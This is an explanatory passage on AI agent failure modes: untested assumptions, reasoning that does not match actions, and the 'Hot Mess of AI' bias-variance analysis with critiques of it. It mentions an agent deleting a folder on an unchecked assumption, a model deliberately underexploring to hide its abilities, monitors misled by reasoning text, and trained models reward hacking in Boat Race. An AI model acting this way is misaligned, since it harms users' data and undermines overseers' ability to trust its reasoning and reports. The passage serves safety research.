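An agent that explores too little may also do damage by acting on an assumption it never checked. For example, it might delete a folder that it assumes is a spare copy, when opening the folder would have shown that it wasn't. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes this failure from forgetting a warning and from having the wrong values. To tell them apart, it suggests repeating the relevant information just before the decision, or giving the agent a way to ask for more. If the agent asks and then avoids the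 harm, the cause was too little exploration. The post has no experimental results, and its author expects forgetting to be more common. But Huang and colleagues found that models tend to underestimate how many facts they are missing, so untested assumptions are a realistic concern.

A gap between reasoning and action creates a different problem for people who monitor agents by reading what they write. Anyone who predicted Gemma 2 27B's choices from its correct UCB scores would usually have been wrong. A model may therefore write a careful plan and act carelessly, or write a harmful plan and not carry it out. The text can still be useful evidence, since Okcu and colleagues found that rewriting the reasoning often changed gpt-oss-20b's move. But the reasoning alone won't show when an agent departs from it, so monitors also need to check the actions. A model could in principle explore too little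 on purpose to hide its abilities, though Arghal and colleagues describe the current evidence for deliberate scheming as limited and often anecdotal.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Harm can come from an agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal, or from one that fails differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind by giving it the same task many times, usually at least 30. They divide the error into

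$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time.

Suppose a coding agent passes a test in 90% of its attempts. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, its average is 0.9, so the squared bias is $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and the variance is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Its error-incoherence is 90%. In fact, for a single pass-or-fail result with success rate $p$ below 1, the measure always equals the success rate:

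$$\frac{p(1-p)}{(1-p)^2 + p(1-p)} = p$$

A very reliable agent can therefore have a high value. RobertM makes a related objection in another LessWrong post, *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, using the example of a model whose error is tiny but almost all variance.

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning or the number of actions on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Longer attempts might come from harder tasks, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar, but errors in the longer attempts varied more. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, for many questions, a long argument can plausibly support more of the possible answers than a short one can, which would explain the finding without reference to the models.

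Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a simpler test, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right target faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. Averaging several answers reduced variance, but an agent often can't undo an action and try again.

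The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This goes beyond what they measured. GPT-4's bandit results varied between runs, for example, but within a failed run it hardly ever chose the best arm. An agent could likewise persistently pursue a different wrong goal in each run. In a reply to RobertM, a co-author of the paper agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured and that they had not studied whether errors within a single attempt are related. Another commenter noted that useful exploration can also count as variance, although this happens only when it changes the final result.

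The conclusion also depends on the reward being right. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear correct answers and warn that bias could dominate in more capable models if training rewards the wrong thing. The reward-hacking gridworlds do reward the wrong thing. In Boat Race, trained models of every size converged on the same loop, so their error was mostly systematic, even though they had reached that loop by exploring too little.
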